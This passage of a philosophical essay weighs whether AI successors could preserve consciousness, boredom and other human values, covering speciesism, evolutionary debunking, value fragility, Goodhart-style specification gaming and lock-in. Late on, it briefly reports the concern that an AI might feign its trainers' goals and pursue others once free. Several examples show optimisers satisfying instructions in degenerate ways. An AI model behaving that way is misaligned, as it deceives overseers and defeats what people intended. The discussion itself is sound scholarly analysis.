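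Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are harder to place. Their founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes the movement as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and says it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The movement's 2022 founding notes mention carrying the light of "consciousness/intelligence" to the stars. Because the notes don't separate the two, they leave open the question that the Outsourcers raise, of what intelligence would be worth without consciousness.

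One researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he wouldn't mind if humans disappeared altogether. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would be consoled if only libraries remained.

### Taking humanity's side

In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006 after his death, Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans and argued that speciesism is not much like racism. Racists usually feel they have to justify their preference with false claims about other people's intelligence or character. But "she's a human being" seems a good enough reason to pull a stranger from a river, and we don't expect the rescuer to also mention her abilities.

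Williams rejected the objection that humans are not important enough to deserve this treatment. He argued that humans are neither important nor unimportant from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thought that people who try to rank species from outside any particular perspective have kept part of a religious view after giving up the God who was supposed to do the ranking. We don't make a mistake when we care especially about one another, because we aren't claiming that humans matter to the universe.

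Williams then imagined aliens who are fair, kind and very well informed. After much study, they conclude that humans are incurably prejudiced and that this part of the universe would be better without us. He thought someone who helped them remove us would be a kind of traitor, and that the right question to ask that person was which side they were on.

The philosopher Peter Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubts the cause. He was right that loyalty alone doesn't justify much. But a weaker form of Williams's argument can survive. A father may save his own child from a fire first without believing that other children matter less. Similarly, people could resist the aliens while admitting that the aliens' lives were as good as theirs. Loyalty may make it permissible to favor humanity, but it doesn't settle how good a future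 without humanity would be.

*Should The Future Be Human?* describes a less charitable alien fleet, which scientists detect on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander expects that even Page would want to stop them if we could do it with a computer virus. Alexander says this would not be speciesist, just as Native Americans were not racist to object to English colonists wiping them out. He objects to the killing, since the aliens violate the basic rights to life, liberty and property.

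In Musk's testimony, Page was answering a question about AI wiping us out, so the fleet is a good reply to him. But machines could also replace us without violence. Suppose that over five centuries people freely choose to have fewer children, and the last of them die of old age among machines they are fond of. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept being replaced if it didn't happen by force. We would still need to settle whether the machines are conscious individuals who care about things like art and philosophy. The case for rights is therefore separate from the case for the four qualities, and a successor could fail either test while passing the other.

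The neuroscientist Erik Hoel would still object to the gentle version. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he argues that we can't apply our ethics to a civilisation that becomes too different from ours. We know what it means to murder a person, but not what it would mean for a planet-sized mind to lose one of its parts, or for someone with endless copies to lose a copy. He therefore wants to keep humanity human, which he tests by whether a civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare and would still contain the lovers, enemies, parents and children that Shakespeare wrote about. A machine with no experience would fail even if it professed to love the plays, because it couldn't appreciate them.

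However, if we really can't judge an alien future, we can't call it bad either, yet Hoel repeatedly calls such futures horrors. His argument from ignorance supports the more modest conclusion that we should be slow to enter a future we can't assess and might not be able to leave. For the stronger conclusion, he relies on a separate claim, that being human is valuable in itself, beyond any happiness it brings. He mentions the plaster casts at Pompeii, where mothers still shelter their children, and the drugged contentment of *Brave New World*, which almost everyone considers a dystopia. Both examples are moving, but the four qualities could explain why. Pompeii moves us because the people there loved one another, and the citizens of *Brave New World* are missing mainly deep attachment and serious art.

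The Shakespeare test also gives strange results. The Babyeaters, who kill the children they love out of a sense of duty, would probably find the tragedies natural, including Titus Andronicus, in which a queen eats her sons in a pie. The Superhappies have no romantic troubles and might find the comedies baffling. A commenter on Hoel's essay made the more basic objection that humanness is a large part of the problem. People care more about avoiding small inconveniences now than preventing a catastrophe later, and they are driving huge numbers of species extinct, so the commenter thought we might have to become less human to survive.

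### The cosmopolitan's own tastes

Yudkowsky does not want to keep the future human in Hoel's sense. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a cosmopolitan critic who accuses him of bigotry. The critic can easily picture a galaxy full of agents who are nothing like us but find great interest in their own goals, and thinks we should let the future go its own way. Yudkowsky replies that he would love to see that galaxy, with beings who trade unimaginable goods and have pleasures he could never share. But he thinks it will exist only if someone who wants it works to create it, because most possible goals would lead to something more like paperclips.

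The critic's galaxy also reflects more human preferences than it appears to. Its inhabitants are conscious, enjoy themselves, discover things and don't do the same thing for ever. The critic wants all this, probably without noticing. Yudkowsky suspects that people who try to set aside their human values remove only the obviously human ones, so they picture exotic planets and don't think of an unconscious machine covering everything in paperclips. Even the wish for the future to surpass the present is one that only some humans have. A paperclip-maker would want its successors to be greater than itself only if they made more paperclips.

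This is a very good reply to people who say they would accept any successor but would be dismayed by most of the possible ones. It doesn't work against someone who really would accept a successor that only made paperclips. Its prediction about what happens if nobody deliberately shapes the future also depends on how often other minds would develop values like ours, and Millidge and Yudkowsky disagree about that.

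If a love of variety exists only in human brains, nobody else will protect variety, which is a strong practical reason not to leave the future to chance. The reply is sometimes taken to show also that variety is good only because we like it, but that doesn't follow. Our beliefs about geology are in our brains too, and the height of the Alps doesn't depend on them.

### Control over descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that fear of AIs is mostly fear of people who are different from us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that we should free our artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become. He says that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants even when they are very strange. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution,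 objects that we would pass on ideas and habits to AIs but no genes, and that our feelings for our children evolved because children carry our genes. In any case, natural selection is a poor guide to what we ought to want, since it selects against using contraception.

Hanson's worry about control doesn't depend on the biology. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that we teach our children values but are revolted by brainwashing that leaves a child unable to question what it has learned. A plan to give every AI approved values goes further, because it requires stopping every other team in the world from building one without them. He called this "value totalitarianism", though he admitted it deserved a place among the options. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad mention a more practical reason for loosening control: AIs with some say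 over their own values might be more willing to cooperate with us.

Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims. The first is that AIs will be more like us than people fear, because companies will design them to fit into human jobs and laws will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for this. An AI could do a human job without having human values, and laws that protect people might not hold if AIs had most of the power to enforce or break them. Fear of difference can also be reasonable rather than prejudiced. For example, if your neighbour likes to murder people, it is reasonable to keep your children away from him.

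Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously. Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously and will keep changing, mostly through competition and accident rather than careful thought. Our distant descendants might therefore horrify us even if nobody built an AI. Someone who fears AIs for having alien values ought to fear those descendants too.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone would be glad to have the values they ended up with. Even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence, so their gladness isn't evidence that their values are good. He suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case locking it in would have been a mistake by his own standards. But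 Hanson can't offer this reassurance, since he denies that reason had much to do with the change. If future values would appal us even after we fully understood them, it is hard to see why we should welcome them.

Carlsmith is uneasy about the possible conclusion that we should control our descendants much more tightly. He doesn't think influencing who will exist is the same as brainwashing anyone. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who loves paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who doesn't, you have done nothing to Sally's mind. But he still feels some discomfort about deciding what later generations will value, and thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to it.

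In another essay, Carlsmith argues that the same fear could spread to other people alive today. Some of his friends would be happy with experience machines, or with one perfect experience repeated forever, which Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly everything. If a small difference in values makes an agent too dangerous to trust with the future, then these friends are too dangerous, and perhaps everyone except oneself is too. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to worry less about whose values are exactly right and more about anyone becoming powerful enough to impose theirs. A commenter added that the same fear would apply to ordinary population growth, which also fills the world with people who don't share our values but doesn't usually leave us worse off.

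His friends' views also make it harder to call the list a set of human preferences. If thoughtful people disagree about boredom and contact with reality, humans may not share a single standpoint that the list could represent.

### Three things that "anthropomorphic" can mean

People who dismiss the list as anthropomorphic may mean that human evolution caused us to value these things, that only humans value them, or that they are good only relative to humans. The first two claims are about history and psychology, and the third is about value, but people often shift from one to another.

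Counting shows that the first claim doesn't imply the third. We can count because evolution gave our ancestors brains that could keep track of quantities, which presumably helped them compare piles of fruit or groups of enemies. Yet seven is prime for everyone, including creatures that never evolved to count. By contrast, a chair height of 45 centimetres is comfortable only for legs of a certain length, and a creature with longer legs would not be mistaken in finding it uncomfortable. Evolution could explain why we value friendship whether its value holds for everyone, as seven's being prime does, or depends on the kind of creature, as a comfortable chair height does. We need some other argument to decide which is true.

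The second claim is probably false for most of the qualities listed, at least on Earth. Many animals are presumably conscious, young mammals play, and some animals seem to comfort one another. Humans and frogs even have slightly similar tastes in frog calls. Only particular forms of these qualities, such as satire or string quartets, seem uniquely human. But even if no other creature valued art, it might still be good for creatures that couldn't understand why, just as it was true for everyone that there are infinitely many primes during the centuries when only a few mathematicians knew it.

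Even if the third claim is true and things are good only relative to human values, the happiness of a conscious machine could still be good. Human values include kindness to animals, which makes a dolphin's happiness good, and they could support a machine's happiness too. Vox's reporter argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to us. That may be right, but a happy machine would also be someone. A person can therefore believe that all value depends on human attitudes and still agree with the view Isaacson attributes to Page, that machine consciousness would be as valuable as ours.

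### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The evolutionary origin of our values doesn't show that they are merely ours, but it might leave us with no good reason to think otherwise. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street used this idea against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what we value. Ancestors who thought they had reason to look after their children left more descendants than any who thought they had reason to ignore them. A realist has to say whether this influence is related to the truth about value, and Street argues that both answers are bad.

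If there is no relation, we would need remarkable luck to have true beliefs about value. Suppose there are a thousand consistent sets of basic values and only one is correct. A process that selects among them without regard to which is correct has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Darwin had already imagined how our values might have been different. He wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Yudkowsky's story about the Babyeaters develops the same idea at greater length.

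The realist may say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect what is really good, just as it favoured those who could see cliffs. Street answers that this is a poor scientific explanation. We have to mention cliffs to explain why the people who saw them survived. But caring for children leads to more surviving children whether or not it is good, so we can explain why evolution favoured it without mentioning whether it is good. She concludes that realism is false, and that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

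David Enoch has given one of the best-known realist replies, which assumes that survival is usually good. Evolution inclined our ancestors to approve of whatever helped them survive, so if the assumption is right, many of their beliefs about what is good were true. They did not need to detect goodness or be lucky, because survival explains both why they held the beliefs and why the beliefs were true.

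Street objects to replies of this kind because they assume a truth about value when the argument is about whether we can know any such truths. A Babyeater could say that eating one's children is good, that evolution inclined his people to think so, and that evolution therefore made their beliefs about value reliable. Enoch can answer that we can't defend any basic source of belief without relying on it. For example, we have to use our senses to check that our senses work. That is fair, but we can check sight, touch and successful predictions against one another, while the realist and the Babyeater have only their conflicting convictions. Enoch's reply therefore shows how our beliefs about value could be reliable but gives us little reason to think they are.

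Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer offered another reply in 2012. They accept that evolution casts doubt on many of our values, such as a special concern for relatives. But they argue that evolution can't easily explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because people who help distant strangers at their own expense don't spread their genes by doing so. They conclude that we must have reached this belief by reasoning, as we reached advanced mathematics. If they are right, evolution casts doubt on a taste for music but not on impartial concern. Yudkowsky's account of sympathy suggests another explanation, in which a general ability to feel what relatives feel could extend to allies and then to strangers without anyone having discovered a moral truth.

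### What each view implies about the list

On a realist view, a list of essential qualities can be correct or mistaken, much as a list of poisonous mushrooms can, and everyone alive might agree on it and still be wrong. Page could be right that our attachment to human forms of friendship is a prejudice, and a successor that cared nothing for beauty could be missing something real. But accepting realism doesn't settle which qualities belong on the list, since Moore and the hedonists who disagreed with him were all realists.

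Relativists think that a claim about what is good is true or false only relative to some set of values. A universe of paperclips is a terrible waste relative to our values but a great success relative to Clippy's. Relativism doesn't imply, as people sometimes infer, that we would be wrong to prefer our own future to Clippy's. The rule that we should treat all sets of values equally would itself be correct only relative to some of them, and most people don't accept it. Relativism also doesn't imply that anything people came to want would be good. If a drug made everyone indifferent to cruelty, cruelty would still be bad relative to the values we have now.

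Constructivists hold that truths about value are whatever follows from the standpoint of a creature that values things. In Street's version, what follows depends on the values the creature starts with. Humans could be wrong about the list if it didn't fit with the rest of what they care about, perhaps because they had never thought carefully about living for a billion years. But a perfectly consistent paperclip-maker would have no reason to change its mind. Korsgaard defends a version inspired by Kant, arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value the capacity to do so, in others as well as in themselves. If her argument works, even the paperclip-maker ought to respect other agents, though it would still have no reason to take up music.

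| | Could all humans be wrong about the list? | Is Clippy mistaken if it rejects the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes, if the list is correct |
| Relativism | Only by the standard of their own values | No, though its universe is bad relative to ours |
| Street's constructivism | Yes, if the list doesn't fit the rest of what they value | No, if its own values are consistent |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | Yes | Yes about respecting others, but probably not about beauty or fun |

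On all of these views, people can protect the four qualities without being speciesist. The views differ more about what someone is doing when they shape a successor's values. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined a generation with the power to decide what everyone after it would value. If there is an objective moral law and its members follow it, he thought, they resemble old birds teaching young birds to fly. If they don't believe in one, they are more like poultry-keepers, who make birds into whatever suits them.

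Carlsmith finds parts of Lewis's book sloppy, but he thinks this worry is real if moral realism is true. People who had stopped believing in moral truth might give the future the wrong values and never find out. Even if they chose the right values, they would think they were imposing their own wishes. Carlsmith has often argued against realism, but he is less confident than many of his readers that it is false, so he wants any civilisation with this power to remain able to notice a moral truth if there is one.

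## Why naming a quality does not specify it, and what one omission costs

Suppose a generation with the power that Lewis imagined agreed that the future should not be boring. Somebody would still have to turn this into an instruction. Suppose also that the builders who receive it, whether people or machines, are extremely capable and do exactly what it requires, but don't care what the people who wrote it meant.

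### Four attempts at one instruction

The builders could follow a reasonable-sounding rule, "Never let anyone have the same experience twice", and still have everyone play one level of a video game for ever. They would only have to change the colours of the pixels slightly each time, a trick that *In Praise of Boredom* mentions. Ten pixels that can each show 16 million colours have more than 10⁷² combinations, so the builders wouldn't run out.

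The instruction needs to require a real difference, so it might be "keep surprising people". *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) includes surprise in its review of measures of interest used to guide learning machines. A machine that seeks out whatever it predicts worst will get stuck in front of a television showing static, because every frame is a surprise, even though it learns nothing from them. A future of static would therefore satisfy the instruction. Counting how often people have met something before works no better. There are more possible things than anyone could ever meet, so nearly everything is new unless we group similar things together, which brings back the original problem of deciding what counts as similar.

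"Make sure people keep learning" rules out both the static and the recoloured game. It is close to Schmidhuber's theory that a discovery is interesting when it shortens our description of what we have observed. Newton's law of gravity, one of his examples, shortens the record of many falling apples. But in 2009 Yudkowsky suggested to him that a machine seeking such discoveries would build boxes that encrypt a regular string of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. A million digits would look random until the key appeared, and then a line or two would describe them all. The box could then choose a new key and start again.

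A fourth version might require people to learn things that matter, and to enjoy it. The builders could meet this requirement by letting everyone discover the law of gravity each morning, with great excitement, and erasing the memory each night. A fifth version could forbid them to erase memories, but it would have to say which kinds of forgetting it still allows, because people forget things all the time and few of us would want to remember every insult.

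### The judgements behind a short word

People can easily see that these futures are bad once someone describes them, but it is hard to list them all beforehand. *Value is Complex and Fragile* gives a more ordinary example. A man named Niel needed a bike that day and asked his remote assistant in India to look for one. She sent him a list of bikes from all over the world. When he asked for a local one, most of her suggestions were expensive. When he asked for a cheap one, she found children's bikes, and when he asked for an adult's bike, she found some that needed repair.

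The same chapter gives the example of an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that makes any outcome you describe more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the device to get her out. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. After many more attempts, you ask for her to be sitting beside you, unharmed, within ten minutes. One fireman brings her out, while the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

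You didn't want that either, but you had no sentence about firemen in your head beforehand. You discovered what you wanted by seeing the outcome. On this account, having a value is more like being able to judge cases as they come up than having a list of rules. Two people usually understand each other when they use a short word such as "boring" because they would judge most cases alike.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, points out that this difficulty isn't peculiar to values. Most concepts, like happiness, are complicated and depend on context. Niel had trouble even with "bike", though he could write back a fifth time. People who locked in the wrong instruction for the whole future would have no chance to correct it.

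The length of a description doesn't determine how much harm a mistake in it would do. *Complexity of value* measures complexity mathematically, as roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce a complete description of what we want. A long description can survive many errors. A novel with a hundred misprints is still worth reading, whereas one wrong digit in a phone number connects you to a stranger. The four attempts to define "boring" suggest that a description of what we value would be long, but they don't show whether it would tolerate errors as a novel does or fail with a single mistake as a phone number does.

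### Leaving out one thing

Yudkowsky thinks that parts of human value are like the phone number. In *Value is Fragile*, he claims that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would leave the future worthless, though he doesn't claim this about every dimension. His three examples each involve a mind that has nearly all of our values and controls the whole future.

A mind without boredom would replay the best experience it could find forever. A mind might also know which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something real. It would feel that it had made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. A mind that placed no value on experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

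A quality left out of the instructions may still appear in the future. A builder whose contract doesn't mention windows may still include them if he likes them or they cost nothing. An omission becomes ruinous when the missing quality uses resources that could go to something in the contract, and the builder cares about even the smallest saving. If variety would reduce total pleasure by one part in a million, a mind that values only pleasure will give up all the variety to gain that millionth. Yudkowsky's examples assume such a mind and that nobody can correct it later.

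These examples also depend on answers to questions on which people disagree. A hedonist would approve of the mind that repeats its best experience, and about half of the people in Weijers's final experiment chose a machine life for a stranger. The strongest example is the future in which nobody enjoys the discoveries, because many people who disagree about the other two think it would contain little or nothing of value. This gives Yudkowsky one fairly secure example, but his claim needs at least two.

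### Small errors and thorough searches

In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace objected that people make this kind of mistake when they write a description by hand. Someone describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils. A program trained on many photographs also makes errors, but the faces it produces nearly always have nostrils. She expected a program that had learned about human flourishing from many examples to come similarly close. Even a written description might be fairly good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

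In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) added that Yudkowsky's examples show only what happens when a component of value falls to zero, so they are little evidence about smaller errors. A mind might have a slightly different concept of justice from ours, or care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy, and she found it hard to see why either would be a disaster. Humans differ at least this much, and one person might even arrive at different values depending on how their reflections happened to go.

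She is right that three omissions are poor evidence about small errors. But a commenter on her 2019 post replied that any mind seeking the highest possible score would find and exploit the bugs in what it had learned. Carlsmith discusses a general version of this reply, known as extremal Goodhart. Two measures can agree closely in familiar cases and still diverge when someone searches far outside those cases for the highest score.

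Suppose the true value of having *n* friends is *n*(1 − *n*/100), because people with more friends have less time for each. A machine that has studied only people with ten friends or fewer has learned a simpler rule, that the value is *n*. In the cases it has studied, the rule is never wrong by more than 1, and more friends are always better. If the machine can arrange up to a hundred friends for each person, it will arrange a hundred, which has a true value of zero.

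Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two measures would diverge. The machine in the example would have done much better if it had also studied people with sixty friends, or if it had stopped at ten because it knew nothing about larger numbers. Grace also argued that errors matter less if people can correct them faster than the system containing them gains influence. Her objection is therefore strongest when the search is limited and correction is possible, and weakest when one mind rearranges everything at once.

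Differences between people raise the same problem. Carlsmith quotes Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. But if each group followed its principles to their conclusion, Alexander suggests, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith still expects that many people, given complete control, would produce something far better than paperclips. If he is right, not every difference in values is ruinous, even under a very thorough search.

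### Understanding a value and acting on it

*Value is Complex and Fragile* also warned that a mind unlike ours wouldn't know what not to do. When asked for a cake, it might use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. Language models have largely removed this worry, because they can produce a normal cake recipe and explain why a game with recoloured pixels would still be boring. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a system called OMNI that uses a language model to pick out tasks a human would find interesting. This keeps a learning machine away from dull or repetitive tasks without anyone having to define "interesting". On this point, events have supported Grace's view that learned descriptions would be much better than written ones.

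Herrmann and Schmidhuber think OMNI's approach has limits. The language model predicts what a human would want to learn next, but a different kind of mind may learn most from something else. What counts as interesting also changes as the learner learns, so an earlier prediction may no longer be right. Builders who try to maximise the language model's ratings face another problem. When researchers searched for the images that most strongly activated parts of an image-recognition network, they often found noisy patterns that look meaningless to people. A search for the future that a language model rates most highly might go wrong in a similar way.

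Even a perfect description of a value would not make anyone act on it. A historian of religion may know every rule of a fast and feel no reason to keep it. In the same way, an AI that wanted only titanium cubes could explain very well why humans hate monotony. *Value is Fragile* is about which values control the future, and it does not imply that such an AI couldn't understand ours.

Companies do train language models to act on human values as well as describe them, and Grace thinks it plausible that such training could come close enough. But she also says it might fail, because a system could understand its trainers' goals, act as if it shared them, and pursue others once it was free to. Its real values might then be almost anything, however well it described ours. Language models have made it much easier to describe what we want from the future, but describing it is only part of achieving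 it.

### Multiplying and averaging

How much value a future loses by lacking one quality depends on how the qualities combine. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest in their Forethought essay that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. A future of happy, free clones could be far from ideal because it lacked diversity, and so could a future of happy, very diverse drones who lacked freedom. They compare this to people whose lives are going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. Without that one problem, these people would have some of the best lives available today, but with it their wellbeing may be much closer to the average.

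In their toy model, a future's value is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is 1/2 to the power *N*, which for five factors is 1/32, or about 0.03. If value were instead the mean of the five factors, losing one completely would lower it by at most a fifth of the maximum.

| Five independent factors | Multiplied | Averaged |
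|---|---|---|
| Average future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| A future better than 75% of the others | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| A future better than 99.9% of the others | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures worth at least half as much as that excellent one | 1.6% | 69% |

A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth 0.73 if we average the factors but only 0.03 if we multiply them. Someone who multiplies will call it a near-total loss, although it does very well on four of the five factors.

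The low figures that come from multiplying the factors depend partly on assuming the factors are independent. A civilisation wise enough to get one thing right might be more likely to get the others right. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average value rises from 0.03 to about 0.17, and the share of futures worth at least half as much as the excellent one rises to 13 per cent.

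The result also depends on how many factors we count. If we split each of the five into two, the average value falls from 1/32 to 1/1,024, although nothing about the future has changed. Fun could count as one factor or as three (play, challenge and discovery). To justify three, we would have to show that each could disappear while the others remained, and that losing any one would ruin the future.

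This model gives no future a value below zero, so it cannot represent a future full of torture as worse than nothing. The Forethought essay also considers a view that totals good and bad things separately and limits how much each total can count. Suppose one star system of happy people is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and one star system of misery is enough to get halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled all 10²² star systems it can reach could then lose about half the value of its future because things went badly in just one. This is also a kind of fragility, but it comes from including something bad rather than omitting something good.

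### Floors and organic wholes

Most people's views probably lie somewhere between multiplying and averaging. One way to describe them is to give each factor a floor, *f*, so that it runs from *f* to 1 and not from 0 to 1. If *x* is how much of a quality the future has, its factor becomes

*f* + (1 − *f*)*x*.

Losing the quality completely then multiplies the value of an otherwise perfect future by *f*.

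| Floor | Value left after losing one quality | After losing two | Average value with five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

A quality is essential, in the strict sense, if its floor is close to 0. Bostrom, who calls a world without consciousness valueless, gives consciousness a floor of 0. Yudkowsky gives boredom a floor close to 0, while a hedonist gives it a floor of 1, because losing it would not make the future any worse as long as the pleasure continued. Someone who thinks that a future without art would be poorer but still very good might give the aesthetic sense a floor of 0.8.

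Moore's idea of an organic whole fits multiplication better than averaging. If the value of a future is the average of its factors, each quality contributes the same amount whatever else is present, and the whole is only the sum of its parts. In the earlier example of the painting, removing consciousness reduced the value from 50 to 1, a floor of 0.02. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks that the feeling of discovery without a discovery is nearly worthless, and so is a discovery that nobody experiences, but that the two together are a large part of a good life.

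But Moore claimed only that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. That allows for wholes that multiplication can't describe. Two good songs played at the same time are worse than either alone, whereas in the toy model more of any quality never makes a future worse. Moore's idea is a reason to doubt simple addition, but we can't use it to choose a replacement.

### How to choose between the forms

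One way to tell whether the values of two qualities add or multiply is to ask whether losing one matters less when the other is already gone. If nobody is conscious, it hardly seems to matter whether the music is good. If that is right, consciousness should multiply the value of music. But losing music might be about as bad in a world with little science as in a world with a lot of it, in which case the values of music and science add. It may therefore be wrong to combine all the qualities in the same way. A more accurate formula might add up several goods and multiply the total by consciousness.

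Gambles can help to set the floors. By the Forethought essay's definition, a future is worth less than half as much as a near-perfect one if it would be better to take a gamble with equal chances of the near-perfect future and extinction than to get the lesser future for certain. We can apply the same idea to art by imagining that nobody exists yet, so that no one dies if the gamble fails, and choosing between two options. The first is a future with everything except art. The second is a gamble that gives a future with everything, including art, with probability *p*, and otherwise no future. If you would take the gamble only when *p* was above 0.9, your floor for art is 0.9. Someone who thinks an unconscious civilisation is worth nothing would take the gamble for consciousness at any probability above 0.

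We can also use gambles to test the toy model as a whole. With five factors and no floors, the average future is worth about a fifteenth as much as the excellent one. A 10 per cent chance of the excellent future, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guaranteed average future. Many people would find that hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that even much milder gambles don't seem obviously right. They reply that we may overestimate how close a pleasant future is to the best one. People often think that one more improvement would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their standards when they get it. That is a reason to trust these intuitions less, but it doesn't favour multiplication in particular, since an additive view could also leave much room for improvement.

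Multiplication is most plausible within a single life or experience, where one quality can change what another is worth, and less plausible between separate worlds. A lack of music on one planet does not make the concerts on another worse. On many of the views in the Forethought essay, the value of each region adds to the total. If half of all worlds omitted fun and became worthless as a result, the other half would keep their value, so an omission destroys the most value when the same instruction governs every world.

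## Proposals for deciding what to preserve

Lock-in is a state in which some set of values controls the future and nobody can change it any more. No one today could make a single instruction govern every world, or stop later generations from changing it, but advanced AI might make both possible. A dictator whose machines never disobeyed could fix a civilisation's values for good, and so could a treaty that AI systems enforced even against the governments that signed it.

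Anyone who fears that consciousness or friendship might disappear has a reason to want lock-in, but it would preserve our mistakes just as firmly. A proposal for choosing what to preserve therefore has to explain both how to choose and how firmly to fix the choice.

### Writing a list and protecting it

The most direct proposal is for people alive now to agree on which qualities matter and write them into something very hard to change, such as the constitution of a world government or the goals of the most powerful AIs. Bostrom's subsidies for joyful minds could help enforce the agreement.

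The best argument for acting now is that losing a valuable quality is usually a worse mistake than keeping a useless one. Keeping a useless quality wastes some resources, but a civilisation can stop when it notices. If it loses a valuable quality, there may be nobody left who wants it back. Unconscious machines would not miss anything, people without boredom would not miss novelty, and people who had never cared about anyone would see no reason to start.

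Suppose that keeping art takes 1 per cent of a civilisation's resources for ever, and that losing it would lower the future's value by 20 per cent if art matters for its own sake. Keeping art is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that it matters in this way. If people expect to settle the question a tenth of the way through their history, and could give up art then, they should keep it for now even if the chance is only about half a per cent. Losing consciousness might remove all of the future's value, so if keeping it took the same share of resources, it would be worth keeping for now even if the chance that it matters were only about a tenth of a per cent.

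But this reasoning could justify preserving almost anything. The Babyeaters could use it to defend eating their children, since a generation that gave up the custom would never want it back. The calculation also works only if a useless quality is harmless. If designers gave a trillion minds the capacity for grief because they thought love required it, and they were wrong, they would cause enormous pointless suffering. The argument is therefore stronger for keeping music and play than for keeping pain.

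A list written now would also preserve today's moral errors. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from an online guide to AI safety, gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and telling it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) advises us to assume that we have almost no idea what the best possible futures would be like, and calls it a great mistake to commit to one vision today. Writers since Plato, presumably as confident as we are, have described ideal societies that now look like dystopias.

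Another problem is that the list leaves things out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, supposes that human psychology contains 245 drives and that somebody copies ten of them into an AI. Even if the copies were perfect, the AI would ignore the other 235, and might keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He also complained that everyone who proposed a few great moral principles for AIs had failed to ask what would happen if the principles were wrong.

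A list could include a procedure for amending it, as most constitutions do. That would help with both problems, but the people making the amendments would have grown up under the list, and they would need a way to tell an improvement from a loss. The proposal also depends on one of the qualities it is meant to protect, because people who cared nothing for anyone born after them would have no reason to write the list or pay to enforce it.

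### What people would want if they knew more

One could ask everybody what to preserve instead of trusting whoever wrote a list. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) cites the World Values Survey, which has found that as societies industrialise and then become knowledge-based, people generally move from traditional to secular values, and from valuing survival to valuing self-expression. If people's values change with their economy, a vote today would partly reflect present circumstances. For example, liberal societies may have spread their values by growing richer, an advantage that could vanish once human labour has no economic value.

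Answers about remote possibilities also depend on how the question is asked, as Weijers found when he reworded the experience machine story. A survey about the next billion years would probably be at least as sensitive to wording.

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is to have an extremely capable AI work out what people would want if their mistakes were corrected. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky defines Fred's volition as what he would choose if he knew better, which here is box B.

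In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred's hatred faded, as he hopes it will, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. In the same way, the AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed together for longer.

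The AI would then act only where the results agreed. It would give less weight to a wish it couldn't predict confidently, one that contradicted the person's other wishes, or one that would be very hard to explain to the person as they are now. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

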